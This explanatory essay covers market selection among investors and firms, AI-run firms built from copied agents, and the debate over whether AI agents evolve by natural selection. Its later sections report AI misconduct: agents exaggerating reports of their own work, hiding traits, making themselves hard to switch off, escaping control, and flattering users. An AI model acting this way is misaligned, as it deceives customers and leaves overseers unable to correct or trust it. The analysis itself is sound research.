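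QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* explains how people with inaccurate beliefs can keep their share of wealth or even take over the economy. Someone who is too optimistic about economic growth owns more risky assets and earns the extra return that these usually pay. Expecting high returns may also lead them to save more. But their wealth fluctuates more, which reduces its long-run growth. QuantEcon's formulas give results for an economy in which annual growth has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and people have preferences that finance researchers often assume (risk aversion of 10 and an elasticity of 1.5 for shifting spending over time). Someone who overestimates growth by 0.2 points a year eventually owns everything, while someone who overestimates it by 0.5 points shares the economy indefinitely with accurate investors.

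The assumption of bounded output could matter most after advanced AI. Blume and Easley warn that their conclusions may fail if the economy grows too quickly. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, especially if their satisfaction levels off quickly as they get richer. In standard models, such a person behaves as if their discount rate were higher by γ times the growth rate, where γ measures both how fast their satisfaction levels off and how averse they are to risk. If one investor has a γ of 1.0 and another 1.1, the difference adds 0.2 percentage points a year to the second investor's effective discount rate when the economy grows by 2%, and 3 points when it grows by 30%. Those 3 points are more than the yearly loss from mistaking a fair coin for a 60% one in one bet a year. Faster growth therefore makes tastes matter more relative to accuracy.

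Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, reached a similar conclusion with a model of a growing economy. If investors' preferences differ even slightly, one whose beliefs are persistently and substantially wrong can dominate the market. If preferences are identical, inaccurate investors eventually lose, but Yan calls the process "excessively slow" with realistic numbers, because small errors reduce wealth very little. A bettor who believes that a fair coin lands heads 51% of the time falls behind an accurate bettor about a hundredth as fast as one who believes 60%, and the ratio of their wealth to the accurate bettor's halves only every 3,500 tosses or so.

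AI could shorten this wait in calendar time if it helped investors make many more independent bets. A trading program might settle 3,500 bets in a day. But AI couldn't make evidence arrive sooner on questions such as how fast the economy will grow over the next 30 years, and beliefs about those questions may have a larger effect on how people invest their fortunes.

### If everyone has the same adviser

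Trammell expects differences in investing talent to stop mattering once AI systems manage people's money, because everyone with the same budget will get the best advice it can buy. If all the advisers have the same beliefs, the entropy term in the survival index is the same for everyone, so no one can increase their share through greater accuracy. In Blume and Easley's complete markets, two investors with the same beliefs and discount factor would stay within a fixed ratio of each other forever.

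Beliefs might continue to differ for some time. Large fortunes could still pay for better advice, as the largest university endowments have, and some owners might overrule their advisers. A trading firm could also start with private knowledge that others would need years to acquire. Trammell expects such knowledge to lose its value eventually, and notes that the Knights Templar were big investors but would hardly make especially good use of an AI adviser now.

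If everyone shared an adviser, selection would not correct its errors, because selection removes a false belief only if somebody else has a better one. If every adviser thought that a fair coin landed heads 60% of the time, a claim paying $1 on heads would cost 60 cents and nobody would lose any share of wealth by being wrong. A lone dissenter with correct beliefs and 1% of the wealth would need about 225 tosses to own half. For questions that are slow to resolve, this could take centuries, during which prices would mostly reflect the shared error.

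An adviser also needs to know what its client wants. One owner may want safety and another growth, so good advice would lead them to take different amounts of risk even if they agreed about the odds. Trammell argues that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same investments available, those who invest roughly according to the Kelly criterion will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything. Owners can also differ in patience, starting wealth, the investments open to them, and luck.

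### Whether lucky early gamblers would dominate

*If all invested dollars are managed by agents, will competition consolidate*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a scenario in which everyone gets the same powerful AI at the same time and tells it to earn the highest possible return. The post predicts that the agents will soon reach similar conclusions and leave each other few profitable opportunities. It also predicts that people whose agents were lucky at the start will own "astronomical shares", and that those who spread their investments will probably fall behind.

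Suppose 1,000 gamblers stake everything on each of ten bets in a row, 1,000 other people follow the Kelly rule, and each person has their own 60% coin. About six gamblers will still have money, each with 1,024 times what they started with, and together they will own about 80% of the wealth of all 2,000 people. If they now switch to the Kelly rule, their fortunes will grow as fast on average as everyone else's, so selection won't erode their lead.

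So the prediction can come true only if the winners stop gambling. If the six made another ten bets, there would be only about a 4% chance that any of them still had money. The prediction also doesn't give any one person a good reason to gamble, since 99.4% of the gamblers lose everything. Trammell does recommend unusual risks to people who want a large share of the future economy and aren't already rich, but warns that "you will probably go bust".

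The gamblers also need to make different bets. If they all bet on the same coin, there is a 99.4% chance that all 1,000 will be ruined within ten tosses. The post's argument is weak here, because agents that think alike are likely to choose the same gambles. But the post supposes that there will be thousands of promising ideas at first, so the agents might spread out among them. If many ideas are equally good, though, cautious clients could each buy a small piece of hundreds of them, for the same expected return with much less risk. Only clients who had asked for the gamble would then have a thousandfold gain or a total loss.

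*Market selection in large economies* (Massari, 2019) gives a more formal example of luck beating skill. An urn starts with one red and one white ball. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour, so the fraction of red balls settles at some unpredictable level. Skilled traders see what is in the urn before each draw. Each unskilled trader has a fixed opinion about the chance of red, and there are so many of these traders that every possible opinion is represented. Someone's opinion will therefore match the level at which the urn settles.

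If traders' coefficient of risk aversion is below 1, the unskilled group saves more and ends up with all the wealth, most of it held by those whose opinions happened to be right. Prices still become accurate. But economists usually assume a coefficient above 1, and a shared AI adviser would eliminate the variety of opinions that the result requires.

People who all follow the Kelly rule can also end up with very different fortunes because of luck. Ziemba describes a simulation of 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14%, which researchers ran 1,000 times with a starting wealth of $1,000. The median result was $17,269, but the worst was $18 and the best $483,883. Staking half as much narrowed the range to between $145 and $111,770. The range is wide partly because the simulated investors made only one bet at a time. With hundreds of independent investments at once, good and bad luck would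 mostly cancel out, and later luck would do little to change the shares of wealth produced by early gambles.

A rival whose fortune kept growing faster would still eventually overtake an owner who had a lucky start. In the earlier example with a 30% return on capital, the thrifty owner's fortune grew 2.7 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's. At that rate, it would take about 260 years to close a 1,024-fold lead.

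## What competition selects for among firms, and what copying changes

If Friedman was right that surviving firms behave as if they maximised profit, we could fairly easily predict how AI-run firms will behave in the long run. The evidence from today's firms supports his claim only weakly, partly because a successful firm is hard to copy. A firm whose workers and managers are software might be easy to copy, and competition among such firms could be much stricter.

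### Success has to be inherited

Friedman said that a firm's behaviour could come from anything, including habit or chance. Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, replied that the source matters a great deal. Selection improves behaviour only if firms that did well keep doing what worked. Suppose 1,000 firms each pick a price at random every year, and those with bad prices close. The survivors will pick at random again the next year, so they will do no better than the closed firms would have.

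Firms also have to grow when they succeed. If the owner of an excellent bakery is happy with one shop, the bakery survives but most people still buy their bread elsewhere. Winter (2016) recalls in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* that in his early models, Friedman's conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman had never mentioned.

The assumption that more profitable firms grow faster looks doubtful. In a 2007 study of French manufacturers, the economist Alex Coad found such a weak link between a firm's profits and its later growth that one could treat the two as unrelated.

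*Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) analyses the case where both of Winter's conditions hold. In its main model, firms can invest only the earnings that their owners leave in the business. A firm that maximises profit then drives out a less profitable one if the owners are equally patient. If they aren't, survival depends on the owner's discount factor multiplied by the return on investment. For an owner with a discount factor of 0.97 and a return of 5%, the product is 0.97 × 1.05, or 1.019. An owner with a discount factor of 0.94 and a return of 8% has a lower product, 1.015, and eventually loses almost everything to the owner of the less profitable firm.

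Blume and Easley found that outside investors can prevent competition from selecting the best firms, although they might be expected to speed up selection by moving money to those firms. Once investors can fund any firm, competition selects among investors, and those with false beliefs may get richer and keep badly run firms alive.

### Routines and why they are hard to copy

In *An evolutionary theory of economic change*, Nelson and Winter (1982) propose that what a firm passes on from one year to the next is its *routines*, its regular ways of doing things such as setting prices, hiring people and repairing machines. Profitable firms expand and do more of what they already do, while firms in trouble search for new routines. Winter notes that large companies make most everyday decisions by standard procedure, without comparing all the alternatives. This could be sensible even for a manager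 who cares only about profit, because managers have other things to attend to.

Much of the knowledge behind a routine is tacit: people can use it but can't fully explain it. Hodgson and Knudsen (2004), in *The Firm as an Interactor*, describe how such knowledge spreads. A new employee can see what a colleague does but not the habits behind it, so they imitate the behaviour and gradually form a similar habit, which may rest on quite different thoughts. Each copy is imperfect and can include irrelevant behaviour.

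One reason the best company in an industry doesn't replace all the others with copies of itself is that it can't copy its people. A restaurant chain can send its recipes and manuals to a new town, but it can't send the same cooks and manager to a thousand towns at once.

### How maximising profit can ruin a firm

Even if firms inherit their behaviour perfectly, selection might not favour those that maximise profit. Dutta and Radner (1999) proved in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* that a profit-maximising firm in their model is certain to fail eventually, while some other firms have a good chance of lasting forever.

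In Dutta and Radner's model, a firm has a capital reserve, and its earnings vary randomly around a positive average. It goes bankrupt if the reserve reaches zero. Profit means the expected value of the firm's future payouts to investors, discounted at the market interest rate. Dutta and Radner chose this definition because a firm that maximised its discounted earnings would never pay its investors anything.

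Each extra dollar in the reserve makes bankruptcy less likely, but by less and less as the reserve grows. At some level, which Dutta and Radner call b\*, another dollar in the reserve is worth exactly a dollar to the investors. A profit-maximising firm therefore pays out nothing while its reserve is below b\*, and pays out any excess above it. Because the reserve never exceeds b\*, there is always some chance that a run of losses will use it up, and over an unlimited time this is almost certain to happen.

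A firm that pays out a fixed amount each year, less than its average earnings, can let its reserve grow without limit. Its chance of surviving forever is

1 − exp[−2(m − w)y/s]

where *m* is average yearly earnings, *w* is the yearly payout, *y* is the starting reserve and *s* is the variance of yearly earnings.

If a firm earns $10 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million, and the interest rate is 5%, then b\* is about $84 million by Dutta and Radner's formulas. A profit maximiser that starts with this reserve will eventually fail, after about 120 years on average. A firm that starts with the same reserve and pays out $5 million a year has an 88% chance of lasting forever. But the expected payments to investors are worth $200 million today from the profit maximiser and only about $94 million from the cautious firm.

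Higher interest rates make profit maximisers fail sooner. If the rate rose to 30% and earnings stayed the same, the profit maximiser would keep a reserve of about $26 million and last about three years on average. If faster growth also made earnings and their variance six times as large, it would last about 20 years.

In the example, the cautious firm returns about $1.11 in present value for each dollar of its starting reserve, so its founder can raise the money if investors can't get more than that elsewhere. Dutta and Radner show that firms with better opportunities than the last firm to get funding have some room to do things other than maximise profit. This room disappears if many equally good firms compete for the same money.

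New firms don't change the result, but they can delay it for a very long time. Suppose 100 profit maximisers start up each year and last 120 years on average, so there are about 12,000 at any time. If ten firms that never fail also start up each year, they take 1,200 years to reach the same number. By then, changes in technology would probably have mattered more than the size of any firm's reserve.

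The result is also about the number of firms, not how much they own. Dutta and Radner mention a related model in which firms that aim only to survive become the great majority, while the few remaining profit maximisers hold most of the wealth. An investor who has received 120 years of payments can put them into other firms, so selection may favour both cautious firms and the fortunes of profit-seeking investors.

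The model is least convincing about bankruptcy. A firm that earns $10 million a year on average is still valuable after a run of bad luck, so investors have good reason to rescue it. Dutta and Radner reply that rescues cost money and may get more expensive each time. They also acknowledge that a firm with a huge reserve might attract a takeover. Still, the model shows that Friedman's inference can fail even when every firm understands the consequences of its choices.

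Dutta and Radner found that the inference does hold if investors can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. In 1999, they considered such copying obviously unrealistic.

### What markets have rewarded

Economists usually measure a firm's productivity by comparing the value of its sales with its inputs. By this measure, a firm can look efficient just because its prices are high. Suppose two concrete plants each use inputs worth $80. One makes 100 tonnes and sells them at $1.00 a tonne, for $100. The other makes 90 tonnes and sells them at $1.20 a tonne, for $108. The second plant looks more productive, although it makes less concrete from the same inputs.

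Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, separated the two by studying products that hardly differ between producers. They used American manufacturing censuses from 1977 to 1997 for 11 products, including ready-mixed concrete, white bread and block ice. These data let them compare physical output as well as sales. They also estimated the demand for each plant's product at a given price.

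More efficient plants tended to charge lower prices, with a correlation of about −0.5. Efficiency helped plants survive, but demand helped more. A plant with demand one standard deviation above average was about 5 percentage points less likely to close before the next census, compared with about 1 point for the same advantage in physical productivity. So these markets selected for profitability, which depended heavily on having nearby or loyal customers.

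New plants also charged less than established ones, so earlier studies had underestimated their efficiency. This suggests that an efficient entrant can take years to build demand. The study doesn't test whether the survivors maximised profit. Demand may matter even more for products that differ in quality or brand.

### When the workers are software

In *What Fully Automated Firms Will Look Like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company in which every worker and manager is AI. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025) quotes Patel's central claim that people focus too much on how clever one AI will be and too little on what AIs can do together because they are digital.

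The simplest advantage is copying. Once a firm has trained one AI to be an outstanding chip designer, it can run 10,000 copies for little more than the cost of the computing power. *Philosophy, technology, and the future of work* notes, in a summary of Patel's essay, that a firm could also copy a whole team that works well together, including its shared memories and division of labour. Human companies have to build each new team from people who may not get on.

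Patel also expects copies to merge what they learn. When a human salesperson discovers how to handle a difficult customer, most of their colleagues never hear about it. An AI firm could collect the experience of 10,000 sales agents, train one model on it and replace all 10,000 with the improved version. Merging is harder than copying a file because the firm has to work out which lessons are true and which only seemed to work, and because training on new material can damage old skills.

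Managers could spread their judgement in the same way. Patel's example is an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, copied enough times to oversee work throughout the company. The firm could then preserve its culture by copying AIs that already share it, instead of relying on new employees to pick it up by imitation.

Such a firm would come much closer to meeting Winter's conditions. Its routines would pass almost unchanged to each new branch, and it could expand without recruiting and training anyone, though it would still need chips, electricity and customers. Faithful copying also preserves bad routines, so the firm would have to vary its routines deliberately, perhaps by changing one branch in a hundred and copying whatever worked.

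Whether copying AI staff rescues Friedman's inference depends on who is allowed to copy them. If every firm can rent the same AI workers and managers, investors can quickly fund a rival to any firm that wastes its opportunities, which is close to Dutta and Radner's special case. If one company owns the best AI staff and keeps them secret, it earns rent that it can spend on other aims. Its owners might hoard capital or fund a favourite project, and no competitor could punish them.

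Copying could also change what makes some firms grow faster than others. If every bakery rented copies of the same excellent manager, good management would no longer give any of them an advantage. Firms would still differ in things that are hard to copy, such as sites, licences, capital and customers' trust. Among the concrete and bread makers, some of these already seem to matter more than efficiency.

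### Clans of copies

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) considers a different kind of digital worker, a program that reproduces a particular person's mind (a "brain emulation"). Hanson expects employers to make many copies of a few exceptionally productive people. The copies of one person form a clan, which may have members in thousands of companies.

Clan members would know each other's strengths and weaknesses unusually well, which would help them trust one another. They would also share a reputation, so an employer cheated by one copy might refuse to hire any of them. This would give the clan a strong reason to police its members. A clan could therefore grow even while the firms that employed it failed.

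Carl Shulman went further in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), where he argued that competition would favour groups of copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group, as worker bees do for a hive. If 1,000 copies all need to learn a new skill, one can study for a month. The group can then delete the other 999 and replace them with copies of the one that studied, which saves 999 months of training. Copies that wanted to go on living would refuse, so their group would have higher costs.

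The group could also test a copy's loyalty by putting it through many simulated temptations, then make its workers by copying the version that passed. Members that reliably shared the same aims would need less supervision and fewer contracts. Shulman thought such groups might help solve global coordination problems, but might also become powerful enough to override human values.

The argument only partly applies to today's AI systems. Developers routinely start and stop copies of language models, so a firm doesn't need centuries of selection to get workers that accept being started and stopped. But copies of one model don't automatically share a goal. If a buyer and a seller use the same model and give it opposite instructions, the two copies will bargain against each other. A firm made of copies may therefore need to control their instructions and memories as carefully as the underlying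 model.

*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) divides the change in average performance into selection between firms and selection among the people and AI agents inside each firm. If a firm's agents were completely identical, all of the selection would be between firms, which is the condition under which Shulman's groups do best. But agents with different memories would perform differently, so selection could also happen inside the firm. For example, a firm that gave more computing power to the agents with the best sales figures might end up with agents that exaggerate to customers, which could hurt the firm later.

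### Would a few giant firms take over?

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because finding suppliers, agreeing on prices and writing contracts make it costly to buy everything in the market. A firm grows until organising one more task internally would cost as much as buying it from someone else.

AI could greatly reduce the cost of organising work inside a firm. Oliver Williamson pointed out in 1967 that large companies lose control as instructions and information pass through layers of managers. If each manager supervises ten people, a million workers need six layers. If each layer passes on 90% of what the top intends, only 53% reaches the bottom. If copies of the chief executive raised this to 99% per layer, 94% would reach the bottom. Patel asks why such a company would pay another firm's profit margin when it could make copies to do the same work, and whether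 the first fully automated company might take over the whole economy.

Patel also gives a reason to doubt it. Planning inside a company can be efficient, but the company needs customers and competitors to show when its plans are wrong. A firm that bought nothing and faced no rivals would have few outside prices to check its decisions against. Much useful knowledge is also local. A copied manager in a new town doesn't know which builder is reliable, and people who know may prefer not to tell a competitor.

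AI could also lower the cost of using the market. Suppose it costs a firm $10 to organise a task internally and $12 to arrange for a supplier to do it. If AI cuts the internal cost to $4 and the cost of using a supplier to $2, the firm will switch to the supplier, even though organising the task internally has also become much cheaper. AI agents that can search thousands of suppliers and negotiate cheaply could let many small firms work together as smoothly as the departments of a large one.

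Firms made of copies would also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a company has 100 branches that share their reserves, each like the earlier firm with an 88% chance of lasting forever. The company will almost certainly last forever if its branches have good and bad years independently, but its chance is still only 88% if they all have good and bad years together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that this problem could extend beyond copies of one model. On one set of test questions, two language models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. A giant firm could use different models in different branches, but it would give up some of the benefits of copying.

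Antitrust law can prevent a very large firm from buying its rivals, but it does less to limit growth from within. American law, for example, doesn't forbid a company from winning a monopoly by having a better product. Even after a court found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, the judge declined in 2025 to make it sell Chrome.

If only a few very large firms were left, competition might reward them for hurting each other. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* shows that a firm with market power can outlast profit maximisers by giving up some profit if this costs its rivals more. For example, a company that loses $1 billion in a price war while its only rival loses $3 billion ends up relatively stronger. In a market with thousands of sellers, the same tactic would mostly help others.

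Past technology has affected firm size in both directions. In a 1994 study of American industries, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that investment in information technology tended to be followed by smaller firms, as one would expect if computers made it easier to buy from other companies. But Tania Babina and colleagues found in 2024 that American companies that invested more in AI during the 2010s grew faster, with the growth concentrated among firms that were already large. Neither study covers AI that can do a manager's job.

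The supply of AI workers seems more likely to become concentrated than business as a whole. A few developers could supply the staff for millions of legally separate firms, which would have different owners and customers but very similar routines. Counting firms would then make the economy look more diverse than it was.

### How close AI-run firms are

The best-known attempt at an AI-run business was a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, run it for about a month. Claude found suppliers, set prices and answered customers, while people stocked the shelves. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold metal cubes below cost and let employees talk it into discounts.

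A second trial later that year, with newer models and better tools, went much better and had few loss-making weeks. Anthropic concluded that one of the most useful changes was making the shopkeeper follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Nelson and Winter would have called these procedures routines. They needed no tacit knowledge, because the developers could write them down and give them to any copy of the shopkeeper.

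The second trial also added an AI chief executive, which was less successful. It approved customers' requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The chief executive and the shopkeeper were both versions of Claude, so they probably shared a tendency to be too accommodating. An AI supervisor may not provide much supervision if its judgement is the same as that of the agent it oversees.

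*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) tested whether AI agents work better in organisations by comparing single agents with several kinds of team in 180 configurations. On financial analysis, which agents can divide into separate parts, a team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On planning tasks where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse. Copying workers therefore didn't remove the overhead of coordinating them, and the best team size still depended on the work.

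The models in these trials are well out of date, so the results probably understate what an AI-run firm could do at the end of 2026. Large companies such as Google have automated much of their coding. But people still own these companies, decide what they should do and answer for them in court, and no large firm has yet copied itself, staff and managers included, into a new market.

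## Whether AI agents evolve by natural selection

A company that can copy its AI workers has to decide which ones to copy. If thousands of companies keep copying the agents that earn them the most, the typical agent will change over the years, whether or not anyone wants it to. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that this is natural selection and that it will probably favour agents that act against people's interests. Critics mostly accept that AI systems evolve in some sense, but they doubt that the process resembles biological evolution, because people still choose which AI systems to copy.

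### Hendrycks's argument

The argument has five premises:

1. AI systems differ from one another.
2. New systems resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, adapt or imitate them.
3. Some kinds of system spread faster than others.
4. Competition among companies and armies largely determines which kinds spread, whatever any one developer intends.
5. Selection tends to favour selfish traits.

Hendrycks concludes that the most successful AI agents will tend to act against human interests.

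The first three premises are Lewontin's conditions for selection. To illustrate the fourth, Hendrycks describes a company whose AI writes advertisements. At first, people tell it in detail what they want. After a successful year, they find it more efficient to ask for a whole campaign, and eventually they may let the AI manage a bank account. Companies that supervise their AI more closely have higher costs and lose business. A careful developer can't prevent this alone, because agents from less careful developers will spread instead.

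In the fifth premise, a trait is "selfish" if it helps its holder spread at the expense of others, whether or not the holder intends this. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mother ready to mate sooner. The lions know nothing about genes, but those that behaved this way left more cubs than those that didn't.

An AI agent could be selfish in the same way. Suppose a company that needs to cut costs has two agents. It can switch one off in a minute, but payroll and customer records depend so heavily on the other that switching it off would stop the business for a week. The company keeps the second agent and may later copy it, even if nobody designed it to protect itself. Hendrycks also expects an agent told not to get caught breaking the law to do better than one told never to break it, because the first has every option the second has and a few more.

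Hendrycks uses "selfish" very broadly. He says that an AI that takes someone's job is often behaving selfishly, whatever anyone intended. Tractors would count too, since they spread by taking farmhands' jobs. So even if he is right that successful AI agents will be selfish, they might never deceive anyone or resist being switched off.

### Where breeding differs from natural selection

The first and third premises are clearly true. The second is mostly true, since even a model trained from scratch usually reuses its developer's earlier designs and data. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions. But they point out that inheritance works differently in AI than in most animals, because engineers can make large changes at once and developers borrow improvements from rivals.

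Borrowing features could slow the spread of harmful traits among AI agents. An animal inherits its parents' weaknesses along with their strengths, but a developer who likes how a rival's agent stores memories can copy only that feature. This protection disappears when people copy a whole open-weight model, or when nobody knows which part of an agent makes it successful.

Boudry and Friederich's main objection is that people do the selecting. Dogs meet all of Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection, yet most breeds are friendly and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses a broad sense of "natural selection", which includes breeding, to establish that AI systems evolve. His prediction that these systems will become selfish, however, depends on a narrower sense, in which nobody does the choosing.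 An animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard AI systems are domesticated too, since people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw.

A domesticated system can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Boudry (2025) says in *The Selfish Machine*, a shorter essay on the same argument, that even hostile governments would have no use for an AI that turned against its makers. That is probably right, but an AI weapon that obeys its owner would still be dangerous to everyone else.

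Hendrycks's fourth premise partly answers the comparison with dogs, because competition may force developers to release systems they would rather hold back. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has often made technology safer. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it, and a disaster can ruin an airline. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics expected competition to erode its standards.

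These examples are only partly reassuring. Plane crashes make the news, and investigators can usually find the cause, but a company may never learn that its AI agent ignored a warning or made up a figure. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that engineers understand AI systems much less well than reactors, and that regulators would struggle to list everything that could go wrong with a technology that has so many uses. But they see no reason why either problem would make AI systems selfish in particular. Plant breeders knew nothing about genes and occasionally got poisonous potatoes, but they still decided which plants to grow again.

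A clever agent might hide the traits that people select against. Boudry and Friederich answer that only an already selfish agent would want to do this, so hiding can't explain where the selfishness came from. But a trait can stay hidden without anyone wanting to hide it. An agent whose mistakes are hard to notice will keep its customers longer than one whose mistakes are obvious, and people will copy it more.

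### What people choose

The economist Tyler Cowen had raised the question of human choice soon after Hendrycks's paper appeared. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), he asked why Hendrycks, who put the chance of doom above 80%, hadn't built a formal model, even though biology and economics both have many models of selection.

Cowen wanted any model of AI evolution to include how people choose and reward AIs. At least in the early days, people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Most people don't look for ruthlessness in an assistant. They can also make an AI's rewards depend on its results, as employers do with their staff. An AI that did no useful work would lose its investors and stop spreading.

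Both of Cowen's points depend on what people can observe. Employers can reward only the results they can see, and people may not notice when an AI that pleases them isn't good for them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues, as Boudry and Friederich do, that people select AI to be useful, and expects AI to become submissive rather than domineering. It identifies flattery as the danger. Chatbots that agree with everything have already encouraged paranoid or suicidal thinking in some users.

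Such a chatbot isn't selfish in any ordinary sense. Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao titled a 2026 article *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*. Selection can do harm without producing anything like ambition. For example, when Pilgrim and colleagues charged the agents in their artificial market for the length of their output, the agents evolved to give short and mostly wrong answers.

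Harris's theory of AIs that design their own successors is one formal model of the kind Cowen wanted. It also shows why losing control of AI wouldn't have to lead to blind selection. As Boudry and Friederich argue, a very intelligent AI would probably plan its successors instead of leaving them to chance. The result would then depend on that AI's goals, and it could be just as bad for people as blind selection.

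### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and AI researcher Steels distinguish two kinds of selection. In *breeder selection*, people set the standard of success and control reproduction. In *ecosystem selection*, systems compete in an open environment and human control breaks down.

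They argue that ecosystem selection reliably produces cheating, parasitism and manipulation, even among very simple systems. In Tierra, an experiment from the early 1990s, small computer programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Nobody chose which programs survived, and parasites evolved that used other programs' code to reproduce. Such behavior doesn't require intelligence, since the rabies virus has none and still manipulates the mammals it infects.

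Boudry agrees that ecosystem selection would be dangerous. The dispute is over whether AI is approaching it and whether breeders can stay in control until then.

Müller and colleagues think that AI breeders face a problem that farmers never had. Farmers have bred cows to give more milk, and a cow that gives more milk is no harder to keep in a field. AI developers select for intelligence, which, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, makes systems more able and more likely to deceive people and escape control. (The centre is Szathmáry's institute.)

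In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a longer version of a commentary for the same journal called *Domesticated, not feral*, Boudry answers that ability doesn't create a wish to escape. Chess programs have been better than any human for decades and are no harder to control than they used to be. This is a good reply to the claim that intelligent systems will want to escape. It is less convincing about whether they could, because a chess program can only choose moves, while an AI agent may be able to write software and spend money. The more such an agent can do, the more harm a bad instruction or an accident of training could cause.

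Open-weight models make control harder because anyone can copy and change them. Even if the original developer selects for obedience, a social media company may select for whatever keeps people watching, and criminals may select for skill at breaking into computers. Müller and colleagues say this looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry compares it to dog breeding in the Middle Ages, when thousands of breeders produced many kinds of dog without any central plan. Boudry argues that having so many selectors makes AI systems less likely to converge on a single selfish type.

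Boudry seems right that selection by many breeders is still breeding rather than natural selection. But that tells us little about safety. Boudry himself draws a comparison with tobacco companies, which designed cigarettes to be as addictive as possible. People controlled every step of that process, and cigarettes have still killed millions of the companies' customers.

### Failures that breeders can't see

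*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, July 2026) argues that breeding AI systems can go wrong even when people control it. As the systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

Suppose an agent makes a disastrous mistake once in every 100,000 tasks, and its developer tests it on 5,000. The test has about a 95% chance of missing the problem. If customers give copies of the agent 10 million tasks a day, they will make about 100 such mistakes a day. If the agent also costs 5% less to run than a safer version, a developer who relies on the test and sees the saving but no disastrous mistakes will choose it.

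Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that breeders selected dogs by appearance and behaviour for thousands of years without understanding what happened inside them. That is true, but a bad litter is a few puppies in one village, and the breeder has years to notice the problem, whereas a developer can put a bad agent into millions of workplaces on the day of its release.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as deception. Müller and colleagues say that AI systems already deceive people and could use deception to gain influence. Boudry calls this behaviour only the appearance of deception. He argues that in evolution a deceptive trait spreads because it works, but a language model's future spread does not depend on whether it fools anyone. When AI developers notice deceptive behaviour, they retrain the model to remove it, so deception should make a model less successful.

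Developers can retrain an agent to remove deception they notice, but selection may still favor deception they miss. A customer who believes an agent's exaggerated report of its own work is more likely to keep paying for it, and a developer who sees the sales will probably build the next version the same way. Agents of that type can therefore spread because people believe them, even if no single agent cares about being believed. Retraining could even make the problem worse if it removed the obvious lies and left the subtle ones.

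Müller and colleagues similarly argue that imperfect control of reproduction selects for the ability to escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this for AI systems that reproduce on their own. If a system can't, even a successful escape may leave no descendants.

### How to tell when selection has escaped control

The distinction between breeders and ecosystems is hard to use without some way of telling which one a given system is in. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose to assess five properties:

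- whether the system can start new copies of itself
- whether its instructions, memories or tools carry over to later versions
- whether it can change them
- whether something, such as sales or test scores, favours some versions over others
- whether it has access to outside resources such as web browsers and cloud computing

Current safety rules mostly depend on how capable a model is and what people will use it for. Rana and Singh would also consider whether the system can "become a lineage."

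Their answer depends on everything around the model as well as the model itself. A customer service agent would have four of the five properties if it kept notes on past conversations, rewrote its own instructions, used a web browser and stayed in service only if its ratings were good. If its owner also let it start new copies whenever demand was high, it would have all five, with no change to the underlying model.

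Rana and Singh ask for measurable thresholds, but the limits they suggest are mostly yes-or-no rules, such as a ban on agents acquiring cloud computing on their own. Such rules would be easier to enforce than a general warning. They don't say how much more dangerous a system with four properties is than one with three, or how closely copies must resemble their parent before selection has much effect.

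### The customer as a breeder

Most selection among AI agents in an ordinary market is breeder selection, and both developers and customers act as breeders. A customer who renews one agent's contract and cancels another's helps decide which type will spread. But customers usually know much less about the agents they choose between than farmers know about the animals they breed.

Suppose a careful type of bookkeeping agent checks every entry, while a careless type skips the checks. The careless type costs less, so its business would grow 10 percentage points a month faster if nobody noticed the difference. But each month, some of its customers discover errors and leave.

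If 4% of the careless type's customers leave each month, it still grows 6 percentage points a month faster than the careful type. By the share equation, it would go from 1% of the market to half in a little over six years. If 15% leave each month, it grows 5 points more slowly and gradually dies out. Below a threshold of 10%, the market selects for carelessness, even though every customer would prefer accurate books.

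*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) finds a threshold of this kind in a more general model, where AIs can reproduce only if people give them something in return. If people target what they give too inaccurately, selection favours AIs with no alignment with human interests. Selection can also favour a mixture of helpful and self-directed behaviour, because the mixture grows faster in the long run than either alone.

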